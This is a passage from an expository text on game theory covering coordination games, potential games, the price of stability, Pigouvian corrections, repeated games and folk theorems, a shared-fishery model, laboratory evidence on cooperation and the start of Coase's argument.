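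In a stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter's rational choice depends on what they expect the other to do, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt*. Hunting stag is worthwhile here only for a hunter who thinks the other is at least 75% likely to do the same. The hare equilibrium therefore survives small mistakes, unlike the bad equilibrium of the joint project, because a hunter who sees a 1% chance that the other will hunt stag still does better by hunting hare.

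*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) studies a version with any number of players, in which the risky choice, stag, pays more as more people make it. Everybody choosing stag and everybody choosing hare are again both equilibria. Larger groups need more trust. If ten hunters are all needed to catch the stag and the payoffs stay the same, each must believe that every other hunter is about 97% likely to turn up.

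People often choose hare. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Subjects chose stag more often when it was *risk dominant*, which in these games means it is the better choice against someone who decides by tossing a coin. But risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play.

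Communication helps players reach the better equilibrium, though how much depends on the payoffs. In the experiments reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), play converged to the worse equilibrium without communication and moved towards the better one with it. The results also supported Aumann's argument about when such agreements are fragile. Suppose two players get 9 each from hunting stag together and 7 each from hunting hare together, but someone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets 8 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who intends to hunt hare still wants the other to hunt stag, since 8 is more than 7. Players would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever they intended to do, so the promise reveals nothing about what they will do. The joint project avoids this problem, because a player who holds back gets nothing from misleading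 the other.

Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which common interests guarantee cooperation, meaning that every equilibrium comes close to the best outcome. Repetition alone isn't enough, because hunting hare every time is still an equilibrium. In their model, two players repeat a common-interest game many times. Each is nearly sure that the other is maximising their own payoff, but allows a small probability that the other is an automaton following a fixed rule. The rule can depend only on the opponent's last few moves (*bounded recall*), and every rule of the form "always play this action" must have some probability. Equilibria without randomisation then exist, and all of them give payoffs close to the best.

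To see why, suppose that both players hunted hare in equilibrium. Player 1 could hunt stag every time instead. Player 2 would conclude that player 1 must be an automaton, and would experiment to find out which kind. The experiments would barely reduce player 2's payoff, because the automaton soon forgets them. Player 2 would then discover that hunting stag is the best reply, and player 1 would get 4 in nearly every round. So hunting hare can't be an equilibrium.

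Aumann and Sorin show with a series of counterexamples that the result is fragile. In one, automata can punish a player forever. Both players could get 3 per round but settle for 2, because each fears facing an automaton that plays its part in the best outcome only until the other player responds in kind, and then punishes that player forever. With three players, two can use each other's moves as a memory, which lets them punish the third indefinitely even if each has bounded recall. If the players disagree about which efficient outcome is best, there may be no equilibrium without randomisation, since each could gain by posing as a stubborn automaton. If randomising is allowed, the theorem fails even for a game as simple as the joint project with its payoffs halved, where average equilibrium payoffs can be anywhere between zero and the full amount.

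Changing when players choose their actions can lead them to the best outcome where repeating the game does not. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) studies two players who prepare their actions before a deadline. Each can see what the other has prepared and gets chances to revise at random moments, but only the final choices count. If the preparation period is long enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a common-interest game reaches the best outcome with probability close to 1. In a stag hunt, once both players have prepared to hunt stag, neither wants to switch, since the deadline might arrive before they could switch back. Either player can therefore prepare to hunt stag and wait for the other's next chance to revise. The result holds even when the payoffs are 1 for the safe action, 2 for the best outcome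 and −10 for a player left hunting stag alone.

The bad equilibrium returns if the players can't see each other's preparations or always revise at the same moment. Calcagno and colleagues argue that some stock exchanges come close to meeting the conditions for avoiding it. For half an hour before Nasdaq or Euronext opens, traders post orders that everyone can see and that the traders can still withdraw.

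### Potential games

In other games, players act as if they shared a goal even though they don't want the same outcome. A game is an *exact potential game* if some function of the outcome, called the *potential*, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the general definition in 1996. If players switch one at a time and only when they gain, each switch raises the potential. In a finite game the potential can't keep rising forever, so the players eventually reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

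Matching pennies has no potential function. Whoever is losing can gain 2 by turning over their coin, and four such switches bring the players back to where they started. A potential function would have to rise by 2 with each switch, so it would have to be 8 higher when the players returned to the same position, which is impossible.

The contribution game has a potential. If it is 0 when neither player contributes, it falls to −1 when the first player contributes, because that player's payoff drops from 0 to −1. It falls by another 2, to −3, when the second player contributes, because that player's payoff drops from 4 to 2.

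| Number contributing | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 |

The potential is highest where the total payoff is lowest. Let *x*₁ be 1 if player 1 contributes and 0 otherwise, and define *x*₂ in the same way for player 2. Player 1's payoff is then −*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂, and player 2's is −*x*₂ + 4*x*₁ − *x*₁*x*₂. The potential is −*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. It leaves out 4*x*₂ and 4*x*₁, the benefits that make contributing worthwhile for the pair, because neither player can influence the benefit they receive. It also counts the interaction *x*₁*x*₂ once, while the total counts it twice. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a model of self-interested vehicles, where the potential and the total cost contain the same individual and pairwise costs but weight them differently.

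A potential therefore guarantees that selfish adjustment eventually stops, but not that it stops at a good outcome. The contribution game is a potential game and fails all four tests. The potential can also be higher at the worse of two equilibria. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, it is 0 when both hunt hare, −3 when one switches to stag and −2 when both do. Both equilibria are local peaks, but the hare equilibrium is the higher one. According to *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026), a stag hunt that people play with all their neighbours has an exact potential on any network, and if the network is connected, the potential is highest when everyone does the same thing. With these payoffs, it is highest when everyone hunts hare.

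Potential and welfare coincide if everyone has the same payoff, or if each player's gain from a switch always equals the gain to the whole group. In *Handover-Optimal User Association Policy for LEO Satellite-based 5G NTN* (2026), users connect to low-orbit satellites, and the potential is total welfare. Every joint optimum is then an equilibrium. Every equilibrium without randomisation is a local maximum of welfare, so no single user can raise the total by switching, but several users switching together still might. The same is true of the joint project, where two people must switch together to leave the bad equilibrium.

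### The price of stability

Even where potential and welfare differ, the potential can limit the price of stability, which is the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the joint optimum's cost. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this ratio as the loss from requiring stability. If a protocol must propose a plan that no player has a reason to leave, it can do no better than the best equilibrium.

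In their model, *n* players each need to connect certain points in a network. Each link has a fixed cost, which its users split equally. A link with cost *c* and *x* users contributes *c*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*x*) to the potential. The next player to join pays *c*/(*x* + 1), which is also the amount added to the potential. Because players switch to reduce their costs, selfish switches now lower the potential.

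A link in use adds at least *c* to the potential and at most *c* times *H*(*n*), where *H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The potential therefore always lies between the total cost and *H*(*n*) times the total cost. Now start from the cheapest network and let players switch whenever they can save money. They eventually reach an equilibrium, and the potential has not risen on the way. So

cost of equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the cheapest network ≤ *H*(*n*) × lowest cost.

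The price of stability is at most *H*(*n*), which grows slowly. It is about 2.9 for ten players and 14.4 for a million.

Anshelevich and colleagues show that no smaller bound holds for every network with one-way links. Suppose three players can share a route that costs 1.01, or each use a private route, at costs of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If all three share, each pays about 0.337, so the player whose private route costs 1/3 leaves. The other two then pay 0.505 each, so the player whose private route costs 1/2 leaves too. The last player would have to pay 1.01 alone, and takes the private route for 1 instead. The only equilibrium costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 in total, or about 1.83.

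The worst equilibrium can be much more expensive. Suppose *n* players can all use either a link that costs 1 or a parallel link that costs *n*. If they all share the expensive link, each pays 1, and no player gains by switching alone because that player would also pay 1 for the cheaper link. The price of anarchy is then *n*, so a good proposal can greatly reduce the total cost. But finding one can be hard, since Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium below a given cost exists.

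Equal sharing of costs matters here. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) studies players who can buy a good and let up to *k* neighbours use it for free. Players would rather pay for the good than go without it. Suppose *k* = 2 and one player at the top can share with two in the middle, each of whom can share with two more at the bottom. The top player must buy, because nobody can share with them. The two in the middle then get the good for free and don't buy, so all four at the bottom have to. That makes five purchases, but three would be enough if the middle players also bought. In general, if an equilibrium without randomisation exists, the price of stability is between *k* and *k* + 1/(*k* + 1) for *k* of 2 or more, and the price of anarchy is *k* + 1. Recommending the best equilibrium therefore gains little, because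 free-riding makes that one inefficient too.

### Changing the payoffs

If private and joint interests diverge, someone with enough power can align them by adding to each player's payoff the effect of that player's action on everyone else. In the contribution game, the first unit contributed gives the other player 4, and the second gives the other player 3. With those amounts added, contributing yields −1 + 4 = 3 more than holding back if the other player holds back, and −2 + 3 = 1 more if the other player contributes. Contributing is then best whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is the joint optimum, in which both contribute.

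This is Pigou's remedy for side effects on others, and economists call such charges and subsidies *Pigouvian*. The regulator has to know how much each contribution benefits the other player and see who contributes, but does not need to know the cost of 5, because the contributor already takes it into account. The players need to know even less, since neither has to guess what the other will do.

Paying for the scheme is harder. Subsidies of 3 each add up to 6, which is more than the 4 that the players produce together. A fixed fee of 3 from each player would cover this and leave both with 2, but the fee has to be compulsory, because each player would rather let the other finance the scheme. The regulator could instead fine a player for holding back, by 4 if the other also holds back and 3 if the other contributes. Both would then contribute and nobody would pay anything. But the regulator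 still needs the power to collect the fine, so this remedy also relies on outside enforcement. (Players who promise each other payments choose the amounts in their own interest, and need not choose these.)

The two-road example from the last section shows who gains from such a scheme. On the first road, where the travel time equals the fraction *x* of drivers who take it, each additional driver delays the others by a total of *x*. If drivers on that road pay a toll of *x*, measured in time, half of them move to the second road, which is the best split. But each driver on the first road then spends 1/2 on travel and 1/2 on the toll, and each driver on the second spends 1 on travel, so everyone is as badly off as before. The whole saving of 1/4 goes into toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if they get that revenue back.

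After this kind of correction, the total payoff is a potential, because each player's gain from switching equals the gain to the group. The joint optimum is then an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. But worse equilibria may remain. In the joint project, a lone contribution helps nobody, so there is nothing to subsidise, and it is still an equilibrium for neither player to contribute.

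Engineers use the same idea to coordinate teams of robots or sensors, and they don't need to raise money because they can program the payoffs. Singh and Brown (2026) analyse agents whose *marginal-contribution payoff* is the amount they add to the team's objective, in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*. Suppose two targets, A and B, are each worth 1 if somebody covers them. Agent 1 can cover either, but agent 2 can cover only A. If agent 1 is already at A, agent 2 would add nothing there and may as well stay idle. Agent 1 gains nothing by moving to B, so the team can remain at 1 even though it would get 2 if agent 1 covered B and agent 2 covered A.

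Singh and Brown prove that in such coverage problems, the worst equilibrium achieves at least half the optimum as long as at least one agent in every pair can observe the other. If any agent cannot observe some other agent, no choice of payoffs guarantees more than half. The designer needs to know who can observe whom and how the value of a target depends on the number of agents there, but not which targets there will be. For objectives where each extra agent at a target adds at least as much as the one before, the best guarantee comes from telling the agents to ignore each other.

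Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, considers a cruder correction that gives each prisoner in the dilemma the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán insists that this is a different game and that a designer should report it as one. The same caution applies to Pigou's remedy, which shows that self-interest reaches the joint optimum under the right taxes but does not show how the players could reach it without them.

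### Large markets

Market prices can align private and joint interests without a regulator to calculate those prices. In a *competitive equilibrium*, as Serrano defines it, each trader buys their favourite bundle among those they can afford by selling what they own, and total demand equals total supply. Traders take prices as given, usually on the grounds that each is too small to affect them.

The result is Pareto efficient as long as people always want more of something, which is known as the *first welfare theorem*. Suppose another way of dividing the same goods made someone better off and nobody worse off. The person who gained must have received a bundle they couldn't afford, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as what they own, or they could have afforded something better. The new bundles together would then cost more than all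 the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they consist of those same goods.

The argument also applies to a group that trades only among its own members, so every competitive allocation is in the core. If payoff is transferable, every such allocation is also the joint optimum. But the core only rules out gains for groups that stop trading with outsiders, so a cartel that restricts its sales but still trades with outsiders may profit.

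The core usually contains other divisions too, and these disappear as the market grows. Suppose a group with *f* fields and *w* workers can produce grain worth 2√(*fw*). A worker and a landowner with one field together produce 2, and since neither can produce anything alone, the core contains every split from (0, 2) to (2, 0). At competitive prices, a field and a worker each earn 1.

Now suppose there are two landowners and two workers, and each worker gets 0.5 while each landowner gets 1.5. Both workers could leave with one landowner and produce 2√2, or about 2.83, which is more than the 2.5 the three were getting. In the core, a worker can get between about 0.83 and 1.17. With ten landowners and ten workers, the range is from 0.97 to 1.03.

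Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that this happens in exchange economies generally. If an economy is copied enough times, some coalition can improve on any division that is not competitive. Aumann showed a year later that with a continuum of traders, each of negligible size, the core and the competitive allocations are exactly the same. Serrano adds that under certain regularity conditions, the predictions of other solution concepts also tend towards the competitive allocations in large economies, so the choice of concept matters less. In small markets the choice can matter a lot. In an example Garrido-Merchán works through, two people each have a left glove, a third has a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The core gives everything to the owner of the right glove, but the Shapley value gives that player 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

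All this requires private goods that people can trade. The theorem doesn't cover the contribution game because its good is public. Adding more players would not help, since each would have even more contributions to free-ride on.

Even with private goods, a finite number of strategic traders generally doesn't reach the efficient outcome, because each of them can move the price a little. Suppose *n* sellers with no costs each choose how much to sell, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Efficiency requires them to sell until the price is 0. But selling another unit lowers the price of every unit a seller already sells, which is a loss to the seller and an equal gain to buyers. In equilibrium, each seller therefore sells only 1/(*n* + 1), and 1/(*n* + 1)² of the possible gains from trade is lost. This is a quarter with one seller, a ninth with two and less than 1% with ten.

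Dubey's theorem on choices of degree suggests that such losses will occur wherever traders influence prices smoothly. A market can avoid them if a small price change has a large effect. For example, suppose two sellers have the same unit cost and enough stock to serve everyone. If they compete by naming prices, the cheaper one gets all the customers. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the price equals the unit cost, so two sellers are enough to reach the competitive outcome.

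## Can repeated play take the place of enforceable agreements?

The two sellers in the last example undercut each other because they compete only once, so neither has to worry about how the other will respond later. Players who expect to meet again can make their future behaviour depend on what the other does now, and this can partly replace a contract.

### Repeating the contribution game

In the contribution game, each player gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. Suppose the players repeat this game with no fixed end and can see all earlier rounds. Each follows a rule called *Grim*, contributing until either player fails to contribute and never contributing again after that.

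Players usually value later payoffs less than immediate ones. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. If both players contribute forever, each gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). A defector gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, that is, if δ is at least 1/2. The threat to hold back forever is credible, because if each player expects the other to hold back forever, neither gains by contributing. So when δ is at least 1/2, both playing Grim is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the agreement to contribute is self-enforcing.

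The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. If perfectly patient players know the game will continue with probability δ after each round, their expected payoffs are the same as before. A δ of 1/2 then means the game lasts two rounds on average. If the players are also impatient, the discount factor is the product of the two numbers, so someone who values the next round at 0.9 and thinks it 60% likely to happen has a discount factor of 0.54. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, describes random endings as the main way to study such games in the laboratory.

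Players with a discount factor below 1/2 can't sustain the joint optimum, since no punishment is worse than getting 0 forever. But they may be able to take turns. Suppose one player contributes in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and both stop for good if anyone misses a turn. Contributing means losing 1 now and getting 4 in the next round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/4. The pair then produces 3 per round instead of 4.

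### The folk theorems

*Folk theorems* describe which payoffs repeated play can support. They are called that because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it. They concern average payoffs per round, with later rounds discounted. A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes, for example by alternating or by tossing a coin that both can see.

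The version in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) covers any feasible payoffs that give every player more than they get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives them exactly those payoffs on average. The proof generalises Grim: the players take the actions that produce the target payoffs, and if anyone deviates, they switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium.

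In the contribution game, the theorem covers every feasible division in which both players get more than 0. Player 1 could average 3 while player 2 averages only 0.5, if a coin toss before each round decides whether both contribute or only player 2 does. Player 2 accepts this deal only if δ is at least 0.8, because defecting would end cooperation that is worth little to player 2. The theorem guarantees that some level of patience is enough for each division, but that level can be very close to 1.

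Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the stronger result that two patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their minimax payoff. The two theorems coincide in the contribution game, where the equilibrium and minimax payoffs are both 0, but differ in many other games.

In the last section's market, the price is 1 minus the total quantity. With two sellers, each sells 1/3 and earns 1/9 in the one-shot equilibrium. Either could push the price to zero by flooding the market, so the minimax payoff is 0. The sellers might want to sustain an arrangement in which seller 1 sells 1/2 and seller 2 sells 1/4, for profits of 1/8 and 1/16. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem applies to this arrangement, but Friedman's doesn't, because seller 2 earns less than 1/9. Seller 2 is already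 choosing its best quantity, and seller 1 could gain only 1/64 by changing its own. If both respond to any deviation by flooding the market for one round, seller 1 loses 1/8 in that round, which deters it from deviating unless δ is below 1/8.

A punishment like this has to be in the punishers' own interest. In earlier proofs by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein, for players who don't discount, players punish anyone who fails to punish, and so on without end. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each punishment in this chain may have to be longer than the one before. That eventually fails when players discount, because rounds far in the future hardly matter to them. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have both players hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. Anyone who deviates during the punishment restarts it. The punishment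 must be long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, but short enough that both players would rather finish it than restart it.

With three or more players, the result needs a further condition. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average below 1/4. In every round, at least two players choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, so the third can get an expected payoff of at least 1/4 by choosing it too. If the worst equilibrium gave less than 1/4, this player could do better by deviating in the first round to get at least 1/4, even if the worst equilibrium followed.

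The three players always receive the same payoff, so the two who punish can't be rewarded without also rewarding the one they are punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require the set of feasible payoffs above the minimax level to have as many dimensions as there are players. Each player's payoff can then be raised or lowered independently of the others', so players who carry out a punishment can receive slightly more afterwards. Friedman's theorem doesn't need this condition, and it is usually enough to determine whether a group of any size can sustain a joint optimum that everyone prefers to the one-shot equilibrium.

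All these theorems show that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Holding back in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated contribution game at every discount factor, and greater patience adds equilibria without removing this one. So some equilibria reach the joint optimum and others don't. (The same is true of the folk theorems for players who can commit to conditional strategies, while a theorem of Aumann's that allows groups to deviate links repeated play to the core.)

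### A known last round

If the players know that the tenth round is the last, neither has a reason to contribute in it, because there are no later rounds to influence. What they do in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so they don't contribute in the ninth either. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier round. The only equilibrium outcome is that nobody ever contributes, whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand.

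The argument depends on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Benoit and Krishna on games with several equilibria, where finite repetition can support many more outcomes. Suppose the players play the contribution game once, followed by two rounds of the joint project, where both contributing is an equilibrium worth 2 to each. They can agree to contribute to the project only if both contributed in the first game. A defector then gains 2 in the first game but loses 4 over the two project rounds, so the agreement can hold even though the players know which round is last.

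Backward induction also fails if the players are slightly unsure of each other. Suppose each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is committed to Grim, whatever their interests. With *n* rounds left, a player who defects gets at most 4. A player who keeps contributing gets 2*n* if the other is committed, and otherwise loses at most 1. Contributing is better if 0.01 × 2*n* − 0.99 > 4, which holds when *n* is at least 250. In a game of 10,000 rounds, an equilibrium therefore exists in which both contribute at least 97% of the time. But Fudenberg and Maskin also show that an analyst can obtain almost any payoffs that an endless game would allow by choosing the kind of irrationality that players slightly suspect, so this approach doesn't settle which equilibrium people will play either.

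In experiments, a known end matters, though not always as much as the theory implies. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with games of a fixed length equal to the random games' expected length, and found significantly more cooperation when the end was random. In fixed-length games, people often cooperate at first and stop near the end. A study of public-goods games by Lugovskyy and colleagues, which Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, found that contributions were no higher overall with a random end but fell less between the first and last rounds.

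### Mistaken punishments

Grim relies on each player seeing exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that both see only a shared signal, which is bad 10% of the time when both contribute and 60% of the time when one holds back, and which doesn't show who held back. Holding back gains a player 2 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 50 percentage points, so to deter it, each bad signal must reduce each player's future payoffs by at least 4. But bad signals also occur in one round in ten when both contribute, so each player loses 0.4 per round on average and gets 1.6 instead of 2. More patience can't reduce this loss as long as punishments fall equally on both players.

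The players can do better if the signs help to identify the defector, because they can then shift future payoffs from the likely defector to the other player and lose little of the total. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this idea into a general theorem. Its central condition is that, for some ways of playing, no deviation by one player would produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax level, as they can with perfect observation. In the contribution game, that includes payoffs as close to 2 each as they like.

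People seem to adapt to noise by becoming more forgiving. In experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which Dal Bó and Fréchette summarise, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Even if both players tried to cooperate every time, the computer would reverse at least one choice in 23% of rounds, so two players using Grim would stop cooperating after about four rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that strategies which start by cooperating and either delay punishment or later return to cooperation accounted for about 47% of play without noise and 74% with it. Subjects often cooperated despite the noise, although in some other experiments with imperfect information they found it hard to keep cooperating until the last round.

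### Punishments that both players would cancel

Another weakness of Grim is that both players would gain by agreeing to abandon the punishment. After a defection, they are supposed to get 0 each forever, although they could still get 2 each. If they expect to forget the defection and start again, the threat no longer deters anyone. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats, because it requires only that no player gain by departing from the plan alone.

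Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin developed this objection into a stricter requirement called *renegotiation-proofness*. In its basic form, the players' plan must never lead to a situation that both would exchange for another situation in the same plan. The contribution game has a plan that meets this test. A player who defects must contribute alone in the next round, and after that both contribute again. The defector gets −1 in the punishment round and the other player gets 4, so the wronged player doesn't want to cancel the punishment.

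The defector gains 2 at first and then loses 3 by getting −1 instead of 2, so the plan deters defection if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Refusing to make amends would only postpone the return to cooperation, because the defector would owe the same penance in the next round. A penance of two rounds lowers the required discount factor to about 0.58. In this game, the possibility of renegotiation changes the form of the punishment, but players who are patient enough can still reach the joint optimum.

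In other games, renegotiation can reduce the best outcome that players can sustain. Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti tested this with a partnership game, using a related definition of renegotiation-proofness by David Pearce. When they added a medium effort level, the highest effort that a renegotiation-proof equilibrium could support fell from high to medium. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the subjects rarely chose medium effort. However, those who cooperated used forgiving strategies more often when the theory called for short punishments, so concern about renegotiation may have influenced how they punished, even if it didn't influence how much they tried to achieve.

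### A shared fishery

In the games so far, each round starts afresh, but in a fishery this year's catch also determines how many fish there are next year. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two countries that fish the same stock and take each other's behaviour into account.

Masoudi and Santugini (2014) restate the model in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*. If the countries leave an amount *S* in the sea, next year's stock is *S* raised to the power α, where α is at most 1. Each country's payoff in a year is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra tonne matters less to a country that has already caught a lot. Under joint management, the countries leave a fraction αδ of the stock each year, but in equilibrium they leave only αδ/(2 − αδ).

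When αδ is 0.5, each country catches a quarter of the stock under joint management, and half remains. In equilibrium, each catches a third and a third remains, because at this value of αδ a country that considers only its own future wants to catch exactly as much as remains afterwards. With *n* such countries, only 1/(*n* + 1) of the stock would remain. A joint manager also counts what the remaining fish are worth to the other country, and so gives each of the two countries only half as much as remains.

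Because each country tries to catch more fish, both end up with less. If α is 2/3 and δ is 3/4, the stock settles at 1/4 under joint management and at 1/9 in equilibrium. Each country's annual catch is 1/16 under joint management but 1/27 in equilibrium, about 41% less.

This happens even though the countries interact forever. Their equilibrium strategies depend only on the current stock, not on who depleted it, so a country that fishes less leaves more for its rival to catch and receives nothing in return. Repetition helps only if players respond to each other's past behaviour.

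Suppose the countries agree to catch a quarter each and to return to the equilibrium above if either takes more. A defector does best by taking 3/8 of the stock, which gains it ln(9/8), or about 0.12, after allowing for the smaller stock that remains. Once the agreement collapses, the defector loses the equivalent of the same 0.12 in every later year. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ is at least 1/2, as in the contribution game. Since α can't exceed 1, any fishery in which αδ is 0.5 meets this condition.

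Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, analysed threats of this kind in the fishery more generally. He found that they can make all the countries better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation remains possible. In the contribution game, by contrast, players can always go back to producing 4 per round. Players can also agree on milder punishments. Rettieva, in *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*, describes schemes in which each player responds in proportion to the amount of overfishing, and others in which a central authority redraws the fishing grounds. The second kind depends on how reliable the authority is, so it brings back the outside enforcement that repetition was meant to replace.

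Expected changes in demand can make the problem worse. Masoudi and Santugini show that if one country's demand will grow, joint management cuts both countries' catches now, to save fish for later. Without cooperation, the country with growing demand still cuts its catch, but its rival, expecting fewer fish to be left in future, catches more.

### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma to find out when people actually cooperate. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, with 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects. Subjects played a series of games, keeping the same partner within each game and changing partners between games. Some treatments had only one round per game. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from studies that Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written, but the main results also hold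 in the other data.

They compared the treatments with two thresholds for the discount factor δ. The first is the level at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, which is 1/2 in the contribution game. The second is higher because it accounts for the risk that the other player won't cooperate. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow Grim or never contribute. Following Grim then gives the average of 2/(1 − δ) and −1, while never contributing gives the average of 4 and 0. Grim does at least as well only if 2/(1 − δ) − 1 ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.6. Above that level, cooperation is risk dominant, as hunting stag is in some stag hunts.

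The repeated game closely resembles the stag hunt. If δ is 3/4 and each player chooses one of these two strategies for the whole game, the total payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 follows Grim | Player 2 never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 follows Grim** | 8, 8 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 never contributes** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Repetition turns a game whose only equilibrium is bad into one that also has a good equilibrium. The players now need confidence in each other, because each would lose by contributing alone. A larger loss raises the second threshold but does not affect the first.

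The pooled results show how many subjects cooperated in the first round of a game, depending on whether the treatment met each threshold.

| | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | Cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation is not risk dominant | Cooperation is risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| **Seventh game** | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

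In their first game, many people cooperate even when theory gives them no reason to, but most of them soon stop. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience when it can't be an equilibrium. They concluded that cooperation develops among experienced players only if it is a possible equilibrium.

Cooperation being an equilibrium is not enough to ensure that people cooperate, since about half of experienced subjects defected even when it was. In treatments between the two thresholds, where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in one-shot games. For the contribution game, this suggests that a discount factor of 0.55 would allow cooperation in theory but produce little of it in practice. Even when cooperation was risk dominant, there was no guarantee that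 most people would cooperate, as in one-shot stag hunts.

Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts about their partner. In the contribution game with a discount factor of 0.6, following Grim is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other is at least 50% likely to follow it too, rather than never contribute. This threshold falls to 20% at a discount factor of 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. It is therefore often wrong to assume that people will cooperate as soon as the folk theorem permits it, but there is good evidence for expecting cooperation when play is very likely to continue.

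The subjects who cooperated seem mostly to have done so out of self-interest. Three strategies accounted for most play: always defecting, Grim, and *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim and tit for tat both punish defection, although tit for tat's punishment isn't always credible in the sense of subgame perfection. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand found that people who gave more money away in a separate task were more likely to cooperate when cooperation was not an equilibrium. When it was, generosity made no difference, and most players said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

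A subject whose last partner had started by cooperating was also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, usually with a different partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that if people's initial beliefs about whether others will cooperate are close to the level that makes cooperation worthwhile, a few early encounters could lead to very different behaviour in the long run, even with the same payoffs and the same chance of another round.

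## Do binding promises of side payments lead to the joint optimum?

Repetition gives people a reason to cooperate only if they expect to meet again. Players who meet once can try promising to pay each other for cooperating instead. Suppose a court will enforce any promise of the form "I will pay you this much if you do that", but players cannot commit to their actions, so each still acts in their own interest once the promises are made. Economists have often expected such players to reach the joint optimum, because of an argument Ronald Coase published in 1960.

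### Coase's argument

*Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) recounts Coase's central example, in which a rancher's cattle eat a neighbour's crops. To put numbers on it, suppose a first steer earns the rancher 5, a second 3 and a third 1, and each steer destroys crops worth 2. Two steers are best for the pair, with a net gain of 8 − 4 = 4. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher keeps two, because a third would earn 1 and cost 2. If the law lets cattle roam, the rancher would rather keep three, but the farmer will pay up to 2 to be rid of the third, and the rancher will accept anything above 1. The farmer won't pay the 3 it would take to remove the second. So both laws lead to a herd of two steers and differ only in who gets what. The rancher ends up with 4 under the first law and between 9 and 10 under the second.

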